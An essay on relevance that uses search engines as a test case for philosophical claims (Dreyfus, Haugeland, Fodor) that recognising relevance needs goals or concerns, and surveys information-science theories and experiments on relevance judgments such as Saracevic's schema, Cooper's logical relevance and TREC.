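# Relevance to a user's need: what search engines show about competence without goals

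## Search engines and the question of whether relevance needs a goal

Relevance is a relation between a piece of information and a person's need or task. A bus timetable is relevant to someone who has to be across town by nine, but not once they have arrived. Information science, which grew up around libraries and later computer search, has studied this relation by experiment since the 1960s, and the web search engine is its best-known product. Philosophers asked how a mind finds, among everything it knows, the few things that bear on the matter at hand, and some concluded that only a being with goals and concerns of its own could do it. Search engines seem to have neither goals nor concerns, yet people send Google's engine billions of queries every day, according to the company's *How Search Works*. The question is whether the success of search engines counts against that conclusion, and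 how far any lesson from it applies beyond search.

### An ordinary search

Suppose someone replaces the washer in a kitchen tap, finds that the tap still drips, and types "tap still drips after new washer" into a search engine. The person needs to know why the new washer didn't help and how to stop the drip without a plumber's tools, but none of this is in the query.

The machine does most of its work before the query arrives. Crawlers, which are programs that download pages and follow the links in them to other pages, have already collected the text, and other software has built an index from it. Google compares its index to the one at the back of a book, with an entry for every word on every page, and says it covers hundreds of billions of pages. The system looks up the words in the query and gathers the pages that might match. According to Google, there are always thousands of these and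 sometimes millions. The system scores each one and lists the highest scores first, all within a fraction of a second. The person skims a few titles, opens the third result, and learns that the washer presses against a metal seat, which may itself have worn.

Much of a search engine's usefulness comes from the order of its results. *The web, the home and the search engine* (Robertson, 2012) describes the online databases of the 1970s and 1980s, which typically returned an unordered set. Users could get thousands of items with no hint of where to start if their query was loose, or nothing if it was slightly too tight. Researchers had experimented with ranking since the 1960s, but it reached working systems only at the very end of the 1980s.

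Two fractions describe how well a search has done. Precision is the share of the retrieved items that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the system retrieved. Say the collection holds 40 pages that would help with the tap, and the system returns 20 pages, of which 15 help:

- precision = 15 / 20 = 75%
- recall = 15 / 40 = 37.5%

Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. A system that returned the entire collection would have 100% recall and close to zero precision, while one that returned a single good page would have 100% precision and 2.5% recall. That single page would satisfy the person with the tap, but a lawyer looking for earlier patents on a device must find all of them.

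Nobody can work out either fraction without first deciding which pages are relevant. The standard of relevance is whatever determines what counts as relevant in a given search. Here the person with the dripping tap supplies it.

### The relevance problem

The philosophical debate began with a technical problem in artificial intelligence. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how a program that reasons in formal logic can represent what an action changes without a separate statement for everything the action leaves unchanged (for example, that painting a box does not move it). With a hundred kinds of action and a thousand properties, a programmer would have to write nearly a hundred thousand such statements. This is the frame problem in its narrow sense, and logicians have more or less solved it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*.

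A broader version of the problem remained unsolved. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued in 1983 that when people revise their beliefs, anything they know could turn out to be relevant, and nobody can identify the relevant part in advance. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the difficulty as explaining how "non-magical systems" manage to think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in a context. "Relevance problem" is the clearer name for this version, since little of the original logic remains.

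*Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006), an interview with the philosopher John Haugeland, includes an example that goes back to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1960. A translation program given the sentence "The box was in the pen" has to determine whether the pen is a writing instrument or a playpen. A human translator knows that a typical box does not fit inside a fountain pen. The program may also store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it stores many other facts about them too, and it needs some way to identify size as the deciding one. If it tries combinations of facts one after another, their number explodes. And if the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the answer may change.

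In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the problem with a story about three robots. R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon but had not inferred that pulling the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started to work out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The last robot, R2D1, tags implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can disregard the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding thousands of them, one at a time, to a list of things to ignore until its bomb goes off.

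R2D1 fails because it has to examine each implication before it can set it aside. Dennett concludes that a workable design "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and selects what is useful without going through everything.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, argue that Fodor made the task too large, because people never consider all the relevant evidence they have. Someone cooking for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and that she raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so they start on the veal without recalling that she once said good veal had become impossible to find. People notice and remember what is easiest to access, and evolution and learning have made that information often useful. By this standard, a recall of 37.5% need not be a failure. Fodor's answer to arguments of this kind was that any system can cut its search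 short, and the hard part is explaining why the portion people do consider so often contains the right things.

A search engine seems to avoid R2D1's fault. It doesn't have to inspect billions of pages in order to reject them, because its index leads straight to those with the right words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search for "banana" and "mandolin". An engine finds the pages that mention both almost instantly, so a process can draw on an enormous store of information without examining all of it. But according to the entry, the real mystery is how a system could work out in the first place that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. The engine in the example doesn't have to work this out, because a person typed the two words.

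### Why some philosophers think relevance needs a concern

In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) drew a stronger conclusion from the same difficulty. The weight of a chess piece does not affect which move a player should make, but it may well matter to a manufacturer of chess sets. Dreyfus argued that facts are relevant "only in terms of human purposes", so every fact could be relevant in some situation. Because a computer is not in a situation, he concluded, it has no grounds for leaving any fact out. Giving the program rules about which facts matter in which situation leaves a similar difficulty, because it then needs a rule for recognising the situation.

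His main example, which Charles Taylor elaborated, is a bet on a horse race. A bettor sees an obituary for the jockey's mother, who died yesterday. Knowing that this jockey takes things hard, the bettor for once bets against the form. Someone storing the fact that people do less than their best after a death in the family would be unlikely to file it under horse racing. A program could retrieve everything about the jockey, including a second cousin's election as dogcatcher, and then check how each item is likely to affect the race. The bettor doesn't sort through facts this way. On Taylor's account, wanting to pick a winner already means seeing the horse and jockey in a way that makes the dangers stand out.

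Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, later emphasized the body more. He argued that what people find significant depends on their needs, size, ways of moving, pleasures, pains and culture, and that a program would need a detailed model of all of these to act intelligently in the human world. He did not think anyone would ever build such a model.

Haugeland put the claim bluntly in a 1979 essay on natural language: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Rousse (2026) quotes and builds on this line in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, but cautions that caring in this sense has nothing to do with being good. Drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. To give a damn is to have a concern, something that matters to a system for its own sake, so that the system has something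 to lose.

*The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes on Haugeland's 1979 essay, includes his anecdote about a friend whose pet rat took fright at a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. She had to let her jeans down in public, which she did "very sheepishly". German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland held that only a translator who appreciates the embarrassment can choose the right one, and that embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a self that can be awkwardly compromised.

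In that form, the claim can be tested, because a program that reliably chose the right word despite having nothing to be embarrassed about would count against it. A second form is harder to test. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the 1979 essay to large language models and treats giving a damn as a condition for understanding anything at all. Someone who holds this view can accept that a machine produces the right output and still deny that it understands. Search engines bear mainly on the claim about performance, because we can check whether an engine finds the right page about taps without settling whether it understands plumbing.

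### The argument from search engines

This reconstruction of the case against Dreyfus and Haugeland has five steps. None of the writers above sets it out in this form.

1. Search engines pick out what is relevant from a vast collection, for needs nobody listed in advance.
2. They have no goals or concerns of their own.
3. So competence about relevance does not require goals or concerns of one's own.
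4. What holds for search holds for open-ended problems, where nobody can say before the work starts what would count as a solution, or as relevant.
5. So a goal-free tool can be competent at open-ended problems.

A goal-free tool is a system that returns information on request and does not select its outputs for their effects on the world.

Step 1 is largely a claim about measured performance. The top results have to be useful to the people who searched, not merely contain their words. On the needs nobody listed, Robertson recalls that studies of real queries in the late 1990s startled researchers, who had mostly assumed that people search for documents about a subject. Many users were looking for a page they had already visited, or trying to order a product or download a song. Step 1 also depends on how much of the selection is done by the engine rather than the user. A bettor who types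 the jockey's name and "bereavement" has already noticed what was hard to notice. If the bettor types only the name of the race and the obituary still comes up, the engine has done something closer to what Fodor and Dreyfus were asking for.

Whether search engines lack goals depends on what a goal is. The company that runs an engine has goals, and Robertson notes that it earns its profits from advertising. Its engineers also adjust the ranking towards some measure of success. Defending step 2 requires distinguishing these goals from any that belong to the system itself, and then giving a reason to think the system has none. It seems easier to show that the system has no concerns, because it is hard to say what a ranking program stands to lose. A goal in a weaker sense, such as a quantity the system is designed to increase, takes more argument to rule out.

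The inference to step 3 works by counterexample. One clear case of a competent system without goals of its own is enough to refute the claim that competence requires them. "Competence" must mean the same thing throughout, and how much the argument shows depends heavily on the words "of its own". In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus considered programs that classify objects by a fixed series of tests, and argued that the order of the tests embodies the programmer's sense of the situation. A ranking may similarly embody the purposes of the people who write pages, link to them and click on them. Dreyfus could then accept step 3 and still maintain that relevance depends indirectly on beings to whom things matter. The engine would challenge his view only if it contributed something that those people did not.

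Step 4 extends the argument from search to open-ended problems, so it needs the two to be alike despite an obvious difference. The person with the tap will know a useful page on seeing it, but no one starts an open-ended problem with such a standard. Dreyfus complained that early AI researchers dodged this difficulty with "micro-worlds", artificial settings whose designers had decided beforehand which few features could be relevant. Haugeland's remarks on science, in the interview with Pagondiotis, raise a related difficulty. He said that research moves forward because scientists give a damn whether theory and observation agree, and that in a crisis they must face the possibility of giving the theory up. For step 4 to hold, a standard of relevance would have to develop during the work without the tool caring about the outcome. Or a person could keep supplying the standard, as people do when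 they reword a query after a poor page of results, but then it is less clear that the competence belongs to the tool.

Step 5 is only the claim that a goal-free tool *can* be competent at such problems, so evidence that tools with goals do better, or that companies prefer to build them, would not refute it. But the tool does have to stay goal-free while it works. A search engine answers one query and stops, while a system that spends days on a problem must also decide what to look up next. It will presumably choose each new query for the information it is likely to return. That is already selecting outputs for their effects, if only on the system's own information, and a defender of step 5 has to explain why this doesn't count as having a goal.

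## Relevance as a relation to someone's information need

To check whether search engines pick out relevant pages, we have to know what the pages should be relevant to. It could be the words of the query, the problem that led someone to type them, or what that person already knows, and a page can do well on one of these and badly on another. Information scientists have made such distinctions since 1959, when Brian Vickery separated relevance to a subject from relevance to a user.

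### A schema with four places

Saracevic (2007) reviewed some thirty years of research on relevance and gave the notion a general form:

> Information P is relevant to context Q along property R, to degree S.

P is the information, or an object that carries it, such as a document. Q is the context, which may be a person's information need, topic, problem, task or state of mind. R is the property that connects them, such as being on the right topic or being useful, and S is the strength of the connection. Each can include several items at once, and the items may change with circumstances.

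For the person with the dripping tap, the places might hold the following:

- P: a page explaining that the washer presses against a metal seat, which can wear
- Q: the task of stopping the drip without a plumber's tools
- R: usefulness
- S: high

If Q becomes the task of choosing a new bathroom tap, S drops almost to nothing, although the page has not changed. Two people who disagree about whether a page is relevant may each have a different Q or R in mind.

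An earlier version of the schema, which Saracevic published in 1975, also included the judge, such as the user or an information specialist. Leaving the judge out allows for mistaken judgments, which would be impossible if a page became relevant merely because a user said so. Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval* (1998), also distinguishes relevance from relevance judgment, which is a value that a particular judge assigns at a particular time.

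Saracevic doesn't keep strictly to this separation. He writes that relevance is "not given, it is established", and that systems create it by matching queries to documents while people derive it from the results. This seems to describe judgments of relevance better than the relation being judged.

### One page and four readers

Saracevic distinguishes five kinds of relevance, which differ mainly in what a result is relevant to. Suppose four people type "tap still drips after new washer" and get the same page about worn valve seats, with instructions for grinding one smooth using a cheap hand tool.

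The householder from the earlier example has never heard of a seat and is willing to buy the tool. A plumber has ground hundreds of seats and wants to know why this one wore out again within a month. A tenant's lease forbids any work on the plumbing, so the tenant has to get the landlord to act. A neighbour had their tap professionally repaired this morning but is still annoyed that their own attempt failed.

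| Kind of relevance | What the page is relevant to | Householder | Plumber | Tenant | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | the query | high | high | high | high |
| Topical | the subject of the query | high | high | high | high |
| Cognitive | what the person knows and can understand | high | low | high | high |
| Situational | the person's task or problem | high | low | low | none |
| Affective | the person's aims and feelings | high | low | low | high |

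System relevance is the same for everyone here because they typed the same words. Some people have argued that it is always perfect, since a system returns whatever matches the query. Saracevic rejects this because different algorithms return different documents for the same query from the same collection, so one can do better than another.

Topical relevance depends on what the page is about, and it can differ from system relevance. "Washer" can also mean a washing machine, so if someone repairing a tap searches for "dripping tap washer", a page about a new washing machine with a dripping supply tap might contain every word of the query and still be on the wrong subject.

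The other three kinds vary from person to person. Cognitive relevance, sometimes called pertinence, depends on whether the information is new, informative and of good quality for the reader. The plumber, for example, learns nothing from the page. Situational relevance, or utility, depends on whether the information helps with a decision or a problem. The tenant understands the page but needs one about landlords' duties, and the neighbour no longer has a problem to solve.

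Affective relevance is the most disputed of the five. An example is the neighbour's getting some satisfaction from learning that the washer was not at fault. Saracevic thinks this kind may underlie the others, particularly situational relevance. Erica Cosijn and Peter Ingwersen, who worked from an earlier version of the list, treated it as a dimension, like time, of every kind except system relevance, rather than as a separate kind.

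An engine that receives only the query cannot tell these four people apart. If most people who type the query are householders with a drip, ranking the page about worn seats first will serve most of them well, even though the engine has not identified anyone's situation.

In 1994, Dagobert Soergel proposed three levels of relevance, each of which requires the one before it. On his account, a document is topically relevant if it can help answer the user's question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and useful if it also tells them something new.

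Patrick Wilson, who joined Berkeley's library school in 1965, gave an example that challenges this order. According to *Patrick Wilson* (White, 2019), he pointed out that someone studying how young children form concepts might get no help from writings on that subject and a great deal from writings about chimpanzees. Soergel's definition is broad enough to count the writings about chimpanzees as topically relevant, because they help to answer the question. But topical relevance then no longer means that a document is about the subject of the query.

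Wilson imagined a bibliography that would list every work under the study it would help most. A biography of Einstein, for example, might appear under new methods of biography. White argues that indexers could never compile it, because they would have to predict what each work might be good for, and for whom. Wilson concluded that librarians would need to start from particular questions and ask what every book could contribute to answering them.

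An indexer can record what a book is about without knowing who will read it. In *Why is relevance still the basic notion in information science* (2015), Saracevic credits a similar distinction to M. E. Maron, who held in 1977 that "aboutness" belongs to the organisation of documents and relevance to searching.

### Documents that answer only together

In 1971, William Cooper, a colleague of Wilson's at Berkeley, defined exactly what it means for a sentence to help answer a question, which he called logical relevance. The definition is easiest to explain for yes-or-no questions, which have two possible answers, a statement r and its negation.

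A set of sentences entails r if r must be true whenever all of them are. The set is minimal if removing any one of its sentences would leave the rest unable to entail r. A stored sentence is logically relevant to the question if it belongs to some minimal set of stored sentences that entails one of the two answers. In symbols close to the ones Mizzaro uses, a sentence s is relevant to r if the collection contains a set M such that:

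- s ∈ M (s is one of the sentences in the set)
- M ⊨ r (the set entails r)
- M − {s} ⊭ r (without s, it no longer does)

The same test applies to the negation of r. A whole document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

Suppose the householder wants to know whether a certain grinding tool fits their tap, a Model 40. The collection contains three documents, each with one sentence that mentions the tap or the tool:

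- a catalogue: "The Model 40 has a half-inch seat."
- a leaflet: "This tool fits every tap with a half-inch seat."
- an advertisement: "The Model 40 comes in chrome."

The catalogue and the leaflet together entail that the tool fits. Neither does so alone, because the catalogue doesn't mention the tool and the leaflet doesn't mention the Model 40. They form a minimal set, so both are relevant. The advertisement is irrelevant because the answer follows without its sentence about chrome, and adding it would make the set no longer minimal.

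In this example P has to be the pair of documents. If someone deleted the catalogue from the collection, the leaflet would stop being relevant, although the leaflet, the question and the householder had not changed. An assessor who read only the leaflet would have to conclude that it didn't answer the question.

Pairs like this have occurred in medicine. Don Swanson noticed that some articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers turn cold and white. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help, though someone searching for Raynaud's syndrome had no obvious reason to read about fish oil. Saracevic describes a decade of such work, in which Swanson and Neil Smalheiser used the published literature to derive links between unconnected areas of medicine. He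 says that clinical tests later confirmed these links.

Cooper's definition requires the premises to come from the stored sentences. If any premise were allowed, the sentence about chrome could be combined with "If the Model 40 comes in chrome, the tool fits it", and in the same way every sentence would become relevant to every question.

Contradictions are another difficulty, especially on the web. In classical logic, two contradictory sentences entail every sentence. Two pages that disagreed about the melting point of lead would therefore count as relevant to whether the tool fits the tap, unless the definition ruled out inconsistent sets. Logicians have developed relevance logics, which block inferences whose premises have no bearing on the conclusion. According to Saracevic, as of 2007 nobody had tried to apply them to relevance in information science.

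The larger limitation is that most useful evidence doesn't entail anything. The articles on fish oil were evidence of a benefit, but finding out whether there was one took a clinical test. Logical relevance also doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about the answer.

### Concerns and changes of mind

Patrick Wilson addressed both points in 1973 with situational relevance, the source of the fourth row in the table. He added inductive logic, in which evidence can make a statement more or less probable without proving it, and tied relevance to a person's concerns. White explains that a concern, in Wilson's sense, is a feature of a situation that could be in any of several states, where the person cares which state it is in.

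The possible states correspond to possible answers to a question, and the person must prefer some answers to others. Information is directly relevant if it is one of these answers and makes something the person believes about the matter more or less probable. It is indirectly relevant if it is not one of the answers but supports an inference that has the same effect.

White adapts Wilson's example of a bank account. A customer believes their balance is at least $150 and prefers that to anything lower. The statement "Your balance today is at least $150" is directly relevant. The news that their cheque for $175 has just bounced is only indirectly relevant, but it makes the belief much less likely.

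For Wilson, news of the bounced cheque is relevant even if the customer never opens the bank's message, because relevance is a relation between the news and the customer's concern. He described this relation as logical rather than psychological. He used "significant" mainly for directly relevant information that is new to the person and either changes their view of how things stand or shows that an expected change has not happened.

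Wilson also distinguished an interest from a concern. Someone interested in film noir can be curious about it without preferring that it be one way or another, and would merely enjoy hearing about a new collection. A concern involves a commitment to act if necessary, so there are things the person ought to know, as the bank customer ought to know about the cheque.

Wilson's definition makes caring part of relevance, much as Haugeland and Dreyfus did, but the customer is the one who cares. The bank's computer can send the alert without preferring one balance to another, provided somebody has already decided that bounced cheques matter to customers. The definition doesn't answer the harder question of how much a system can do when nobody has made that decision for it.

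Harter (1992), in *Psychological relevance and information science*, started instead from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of how listeners understand speech. According to the theory, other things being equal, an input is more relevant to a person the more it improves what they think, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process.

Harter applied this to documents, holding that a document is relevant if it changes the reader's state of mind in the context in which they meet it. He rejected topical relevance because, in his words, "The user is ignored." He also discussed articles that were not on the subjects he was researching and explained how they were still relevant to him.

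In Harter's account, relevance depends on when someone reads a document. The page about worn seats changes the householder's thinking on the first reading but hardly at all on the second. Reading order matters too, since someone who has read one good introduction may learn little from another. Under the rule about effort, a short, clear page can be more relevant than a technical manual with the same facts.

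The two accounts disagree about the unopened message from the bank. It changes nothing in the customer's mind, so Harter would have to call it irrelevant until they read it. A forged message saying that the account was empty would change the customer's beliefs a great deal, so the same theory would have to count it as highly relevant, which is awkward. Sperber and Wilson's later work partly avoids this problem by counting only positive effects.

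Saracevic admired Harter's attempt to give relevance a theoretical footing, but thought Harter had borrowed the theory's vocabulary without really building on it. He also complained that nobody had tested either the original theory or Harter's version. It is not obvious how to test them, since a test would need a record of what readers thought before and after reading each document. Wilson's account is no easier to apply on a large scale, because it requires a list of each person's concerns and preferences. People who evaluate retrieval systems have mostly settled for judging whether a document matches the topic of the query.

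### The need behind the query

An information need is what a person would have to find out to get on with a task, whether or not they can state it. The task is what they are trying to do, which for the householder is stopping the drip. A want is what the person would like to be given, perhaps a two-minute video, and the query is only the words they type.

Patrick Wilson wrote in 1977 that a person needs information, rather than merely wanting it, if they would make a worse decision without it. This makes needs a matter of fact about means and ends, so people can be wrong about what they need. Suppose the tenant wants instructions for grinding the seat, but following them would break the lease. The tenant instead needs to know how to give the landlord proper notice.

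The test is hard to apply in advance because it compares the decision someone makes with the one they would have made with information they don't yet have. It is also a reason to be careful about using user satisfaction to measure success, since people who don't know what they missed can be happy with a poor answer. Wilson thought systems should aim to meet people's needs and wants, and that a user's satisfaction did not show that a system had done so.

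Robert Taylor (1968) described four forms that a question can take on its way to a library or a search system:

1. the visceral need, which is real but unexpressed
2. the conscious need, which is the person's own mental description of it
3. the formalised need, as the person would put it if there were no system to deal with
4. the compromised need, as they actually present it to the system

Mizzaro uses a similar set of levels in an example of how a need can be distorted before it becomes a query. A professor asks a student for a ten-page paper on practical applications of artificial intelligence to information filtering. The student is unsure what filtering is, confuses it with retrieval, and asks a librarian for "documents about applications of artificial intelligence to information retrieval", leaving out "practical". The librarian then enters "artificial intelligence AND information retrieval".

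The student first needs an explanation of information filtering, but nothing in the query would lead a system to one. Every document returned could match the query, and the student could still write the wrong paper. A better ranking algorithm would not help much, because the mistake happened before the search began.

Mizzaro uses these levels to count the kinds of relevance. The real need, the need as the person perceives it, the request and the query can each be paired with a document, a stand-in for it such as a title and abstract, or the information the reader takes from it. Each of these 12 pairs can be judged by topic, task, context or any combination of the three, which makes seven possibilities. This gives 84 kinds of relevance, before allowing for changes over time.

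The scheme's 84 terms are more than most people would want, but they show how much the relevance a system measures differs from the relevance a user cares about. A typical retrieval system compares the topic of the query with that of a stand-in for the document. The user cares whether the information meets their real need, given their task and context. In Mizzaro's terms, the system uses the simpler relation to estimate the more complicated one.

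Even a careful searcher may be unable to express their need in a query. Nicholas Belkin and his colleagues argued in 1982 that people search because of an "anomalous state of knowledge" (ASK). They recognise that they don't know enough to solve a problem, but cannot specify what is missing because doing so would require some of the knowledge they lack. The householder could not have asked about the tap's seat because they did not know that taps have one.

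Belkin's group concluded that a system should work from a description of the person's problem and not require a statement of the missing information. The query "tap still drips after new washer" is such a description. It describes only a symptom, but the engine returns a page about the cause because people who write about worn seats usually mention the symptom too. The crucial word therefore came from someone else's writing and not from the householder. This supports the claim that the engine does more than return what the user already knew, but not the claim that it worked out the connection itself.

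Some queries are less helpful. Peter Ingwersen found that people tend to reduce a need to a few labels or keywords, even when they could have said more. A householder who typed only "tap washer" would have left out the drip and the failed repair. The need may also change as the person reads the results.

### When the user is mistaken

If a need is a matter of fact, why should the user decide what is relevant? Swanson gave one common answer in 1986, when he described a subjective sense of relevance in which "the requester is the final arbiter". He contrasted it with an objective sense, in which a document is relevant because of its logical relation to the request.

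Birger Hjørland, a Danish information scientist, has objected to letting the individual user decide what is relevant. According to Saracevic, Hjørland complained in 2002 that the cognitive view turns questions about knowledge into questions about individual psychology. In a paper with Frank Sejer Christensen that year, Hjørland proposed that something is relevant to a task if it makes achieving the task's goal more likely. This definition doesn't refer to what the user thinks. Whether a document makes success more likely depends on how the world works, and the best available guide to that is usually current knowledge in the field.

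Suppose a patient with high blood pressure is convinced that certain herbal drops will cure it, although trials have shown that the drops do nothing. The patient searches for the right dose and finds two pages. One is a dosing guide from a company that sells the drops, and the other summarizes the trials and lists treatments that work. The patient marks the guide as relevant, dismisses the summary and leaves satisfied.

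If the task is to lower the patient's blood pressure, Hjørland's definition reverses these verdicts, because the guide does not make success any more likely and the summary might. The patient was wrong about relevance because they were wrong about medicine. It seems hard to deny this without also saying that the bounced cheque was irrelevant to a customer who threw the letter away.

A defender of the user-centred view can reply that the summary won't help a patient who closes it after two lines. Information helps people only if it connects with what they already believe. For this patient, the most relevant page may be one that explains why the drops seemed to work. For example, blood pressure varies from day to day, and people tend to start a remedy after a bad reading. Choosing that page requires knowledge of the patient as well as of medicine. This is a good reply, but it concerns how best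 to reach the goal, and Hjørland could accept it.

A stronger reply is that Hjørland's definition needs a goal, and medicine cannot supply one. Suppose the patient has tried the standard drugs, knows the risks of stopping, and would rather accept those risks than the side effects. A doctor may be right about what the drugs do to blood pressure, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to decide how much tiredness a lower reading is worth. If the patient's goal is to live comfortably for the next few years, different documents become relevant. Following the dosing guide still won't lower anyone's blood pressure, but a list of the drops' interactions with other medicines might matter a great deal.

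It is also hard to say whose knowledge counts as the best. Hjørland himself compared four schools of thought about knowledge (empiricism, rationalism, historicism and pragmatism) and argued that each leads to a different criterion of relevance. An empiricist might want the trial results on the drops, while a pragmatist would first ask what the results are for and whose values they serve. Patrick Wilson remarked that truth has no distinguishing mark, so people have to make do with the best attested opinion. Because that opinion changes over time, a document that experts dismiss today could turn out to have been relevant all along.

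That doesn't support the patient's verdict, because the chance that an expert is wrong isn't evidence that the drops work. The objection defeats the idea that a page is relevant because the user thinks so. But relevance still depends on the user, who sets the goal and decides what is worth giving up for it. Wilson's account already makes this division, since it takes the preferences from the person and the facts about means and ends from the world. He and Hjørland are closer than the usual contrast between user-centred and field-centred views suggests.

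### What "user-relative" can mean

When people say that relevance is relative to the user, they may mean that it is relative to the user's opinion, situation or interests.

If relevance depends on the patient's opinion, the dosing guide is relevant and the summary of trials is not. This version of relevance is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask people or watch what they click on. It also implies that people can't be wrong about what is relevant to them.

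Relevance to a person's situation depends on their task, what they already know and what they can do about it. The patient has high blood pressure and wants it lower, so the summary is relevant whatever they think of it. An outsider can often establish this, sometimes better than the user can, but needs to know much more than the query.

A person's interests, in the sense of what is good for them, may go beyond their present task. If a patient searches only for a cheaper supplier of the drops, the trials don't help with that task, but they still bear on the patient's health. Calling the summary relevant here requires deciding that the patient's health matters more than the task they chose. An engine that ranked pages on this basis would be acting on a view about how people should live.

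On all three readings, the user is the one to whom something matters, so Dreyfus can be right that relevance depends on human purposes even if the engine has none. This doesn't show that an engine can find what serves those purposes. Evidence for that has to come from tests, and if a test recorded only users' opinions, the engine would get a perfect score for sending the patient to the dosing guide.

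## What experiments on relevance judgments have found

Step 1 of the argument from search engines says that they pick out what is relevant. Whether this is true depends on who judged the results and what they took "relevant" to mean. In most published tests, people judged the results on behalf of an imagined user, mainly by deciding whether each document was on topic.

### The Cranfield and TREC method

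The first attempt to test retrieval systems ended in a dispute about relevance. In the early 1950s, a US military agency and a company called Documentation Inc. each indexed the same 15,000 documents in its own way and searched them for the same 98 requests. Saracevic (2008) recounts in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* that the two groups judged the results separately and disagreed about most of them. Even after each group reconsidered the other's choices, they agreed on only 30.9%. The test went no further, and later researchers avoided the problem by relying on one judge per query.

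Cyril Cleverdon led the tests that became the model for the field, at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. In the first series, people based each question on a particular document in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that document. In the second series, researchers who had recently published aeronautics papers supplied the questions behind their work and judged how relevant a set of references was to those questions. Cleverdon's team shared the documents, questions and judgments, so others could score a new system without recruiting judges.

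The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, applies this method on a larger scale:

1. An assessor writes a topic, which is a statement of what someone wants to find.
2. Research teams run their systems on the same topics and documents, and submit ranked lists.
3. The organisers merge the top results from these lists into a pool.
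4. The assessor who wrote the topic judges each document in the pool.
5. The organisers score every system against these judgments, usually counting unjudged documents as irrelevant.

Pooling means the assessor doesn't have to read the whole collection. But a relevant document that every system missed never enters the pool, so missing it doesn't lower any system's measured recall.

Saracevic (2007) lists five assumptions behind such tests: that relevance is only a matter of topic, that a document is either relevant or not, that the other documents a judge has seen make no difference, that judgments don't change over time, and that judges agree with one another (or their disagreements don't affect the results). He concludes that none of them holds. For example, when 132 students searched the web and evaluated what they found, novelty mattered to them as well as topic. Still, he credits tests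 built on these assumptions with much of the improvement in retrieval since the 1960s.

Tests in which people judge results for their own needs are rarer because they are harder to arrange. In 1969 Wilfrid Lancaster reported on 299 questions that regular users had put to MEDLARS, a medical literature service. The users judged the articles themselves, and the service averaged 50% precision and 58% recall.

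### What sways a judge

Cuadra and Katter (1967), in *Opening the Black Box of 'Relevance'*, asked 140 judges to rate nine abstracts against several short statements of what someone wanted to know. The judges then rated the same abstracts against the same statements again, each adopting one of 14 "use orientations", or attitudes about what the documents were for. The assigned use had a marked effect on the ratings.

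This result doesn't necessarily mean the judges were careless, since Q had changed in Saracevic's schema and a different answer could be correct. But when a test leaves the intended use unstated, each judge can fill in their own. Cuadra and Katter hoped such studies would reveal when one person can accurately simulate another's use orientation, which is roughly what a hired assessor has to do.

In *A field experimental approach to the study of relevance assessments*, Rees and Schultz (1967) reported on 153 judges in seven groups, who assessed 16 documents on diabetes for each of three stages of a real research project. According to Saracevic, agreement within a group ranged from 40%, among medical librarians who did not do searches, to 58%, among medical experts who did research. In *Relevance*, a 1997 history of the subject, Mizzaro adds that Rees and Schultz identified about 40 variables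 that affected judgments, and that judges became stricter as they received more information.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a 1964 experiment that Saracevic describes, 46 technical professionals said which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then did so again a month later. Their two sets of judgments agreed 54% of the time for full texts and 70% for bibliographic citations. Having a real interest in the matter did not make their judgments stable. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, since a report is less informative the second time someone reads it.

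### Why the ranking of systems barely changes

When judges disagree this much, a test might measure little more than the judge's taste. Ellen Voorhees of NIST examined this possibility in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), which compared the scores that the same systems received from different assessors.

For nearly 50 topics from TREC's fourth year, two more assessors judged up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and up to 200 that the assessor had called irrelevant. On average, all three accepted 30% of the documents that at least one of them accepted, a measure called overlap. In a second study, assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics from the sixth year, and the overlap was 33%.

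Voorhees then ranked 33 retrieval methods in the first study and 74 in the second, using different sets of judgments. To compare two rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau. With C pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings, and D pairs in opposite orders:

> τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The value of τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. NIST reports a mean τ of 0.938 between rankings based on different sets of judgments, so only about 3% of pairs changed order.

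Two assessors can disagree about many pages and still rank systems in the same order. Suppose two systems each return 20 pages, with no pages in common. A lenient assessor accepts 12 pages from the first system and 8 from the second, while a strict assessor accepts only 6 and 4 of these. The overlap between the assessors is 50%, and the strict one halves both systems' precision, from 60% and 40% to 30% and 20%, but the first system is still ahead. The order would change only if the strict assessor rejected a much larger share of the first system's pages than of the second's.

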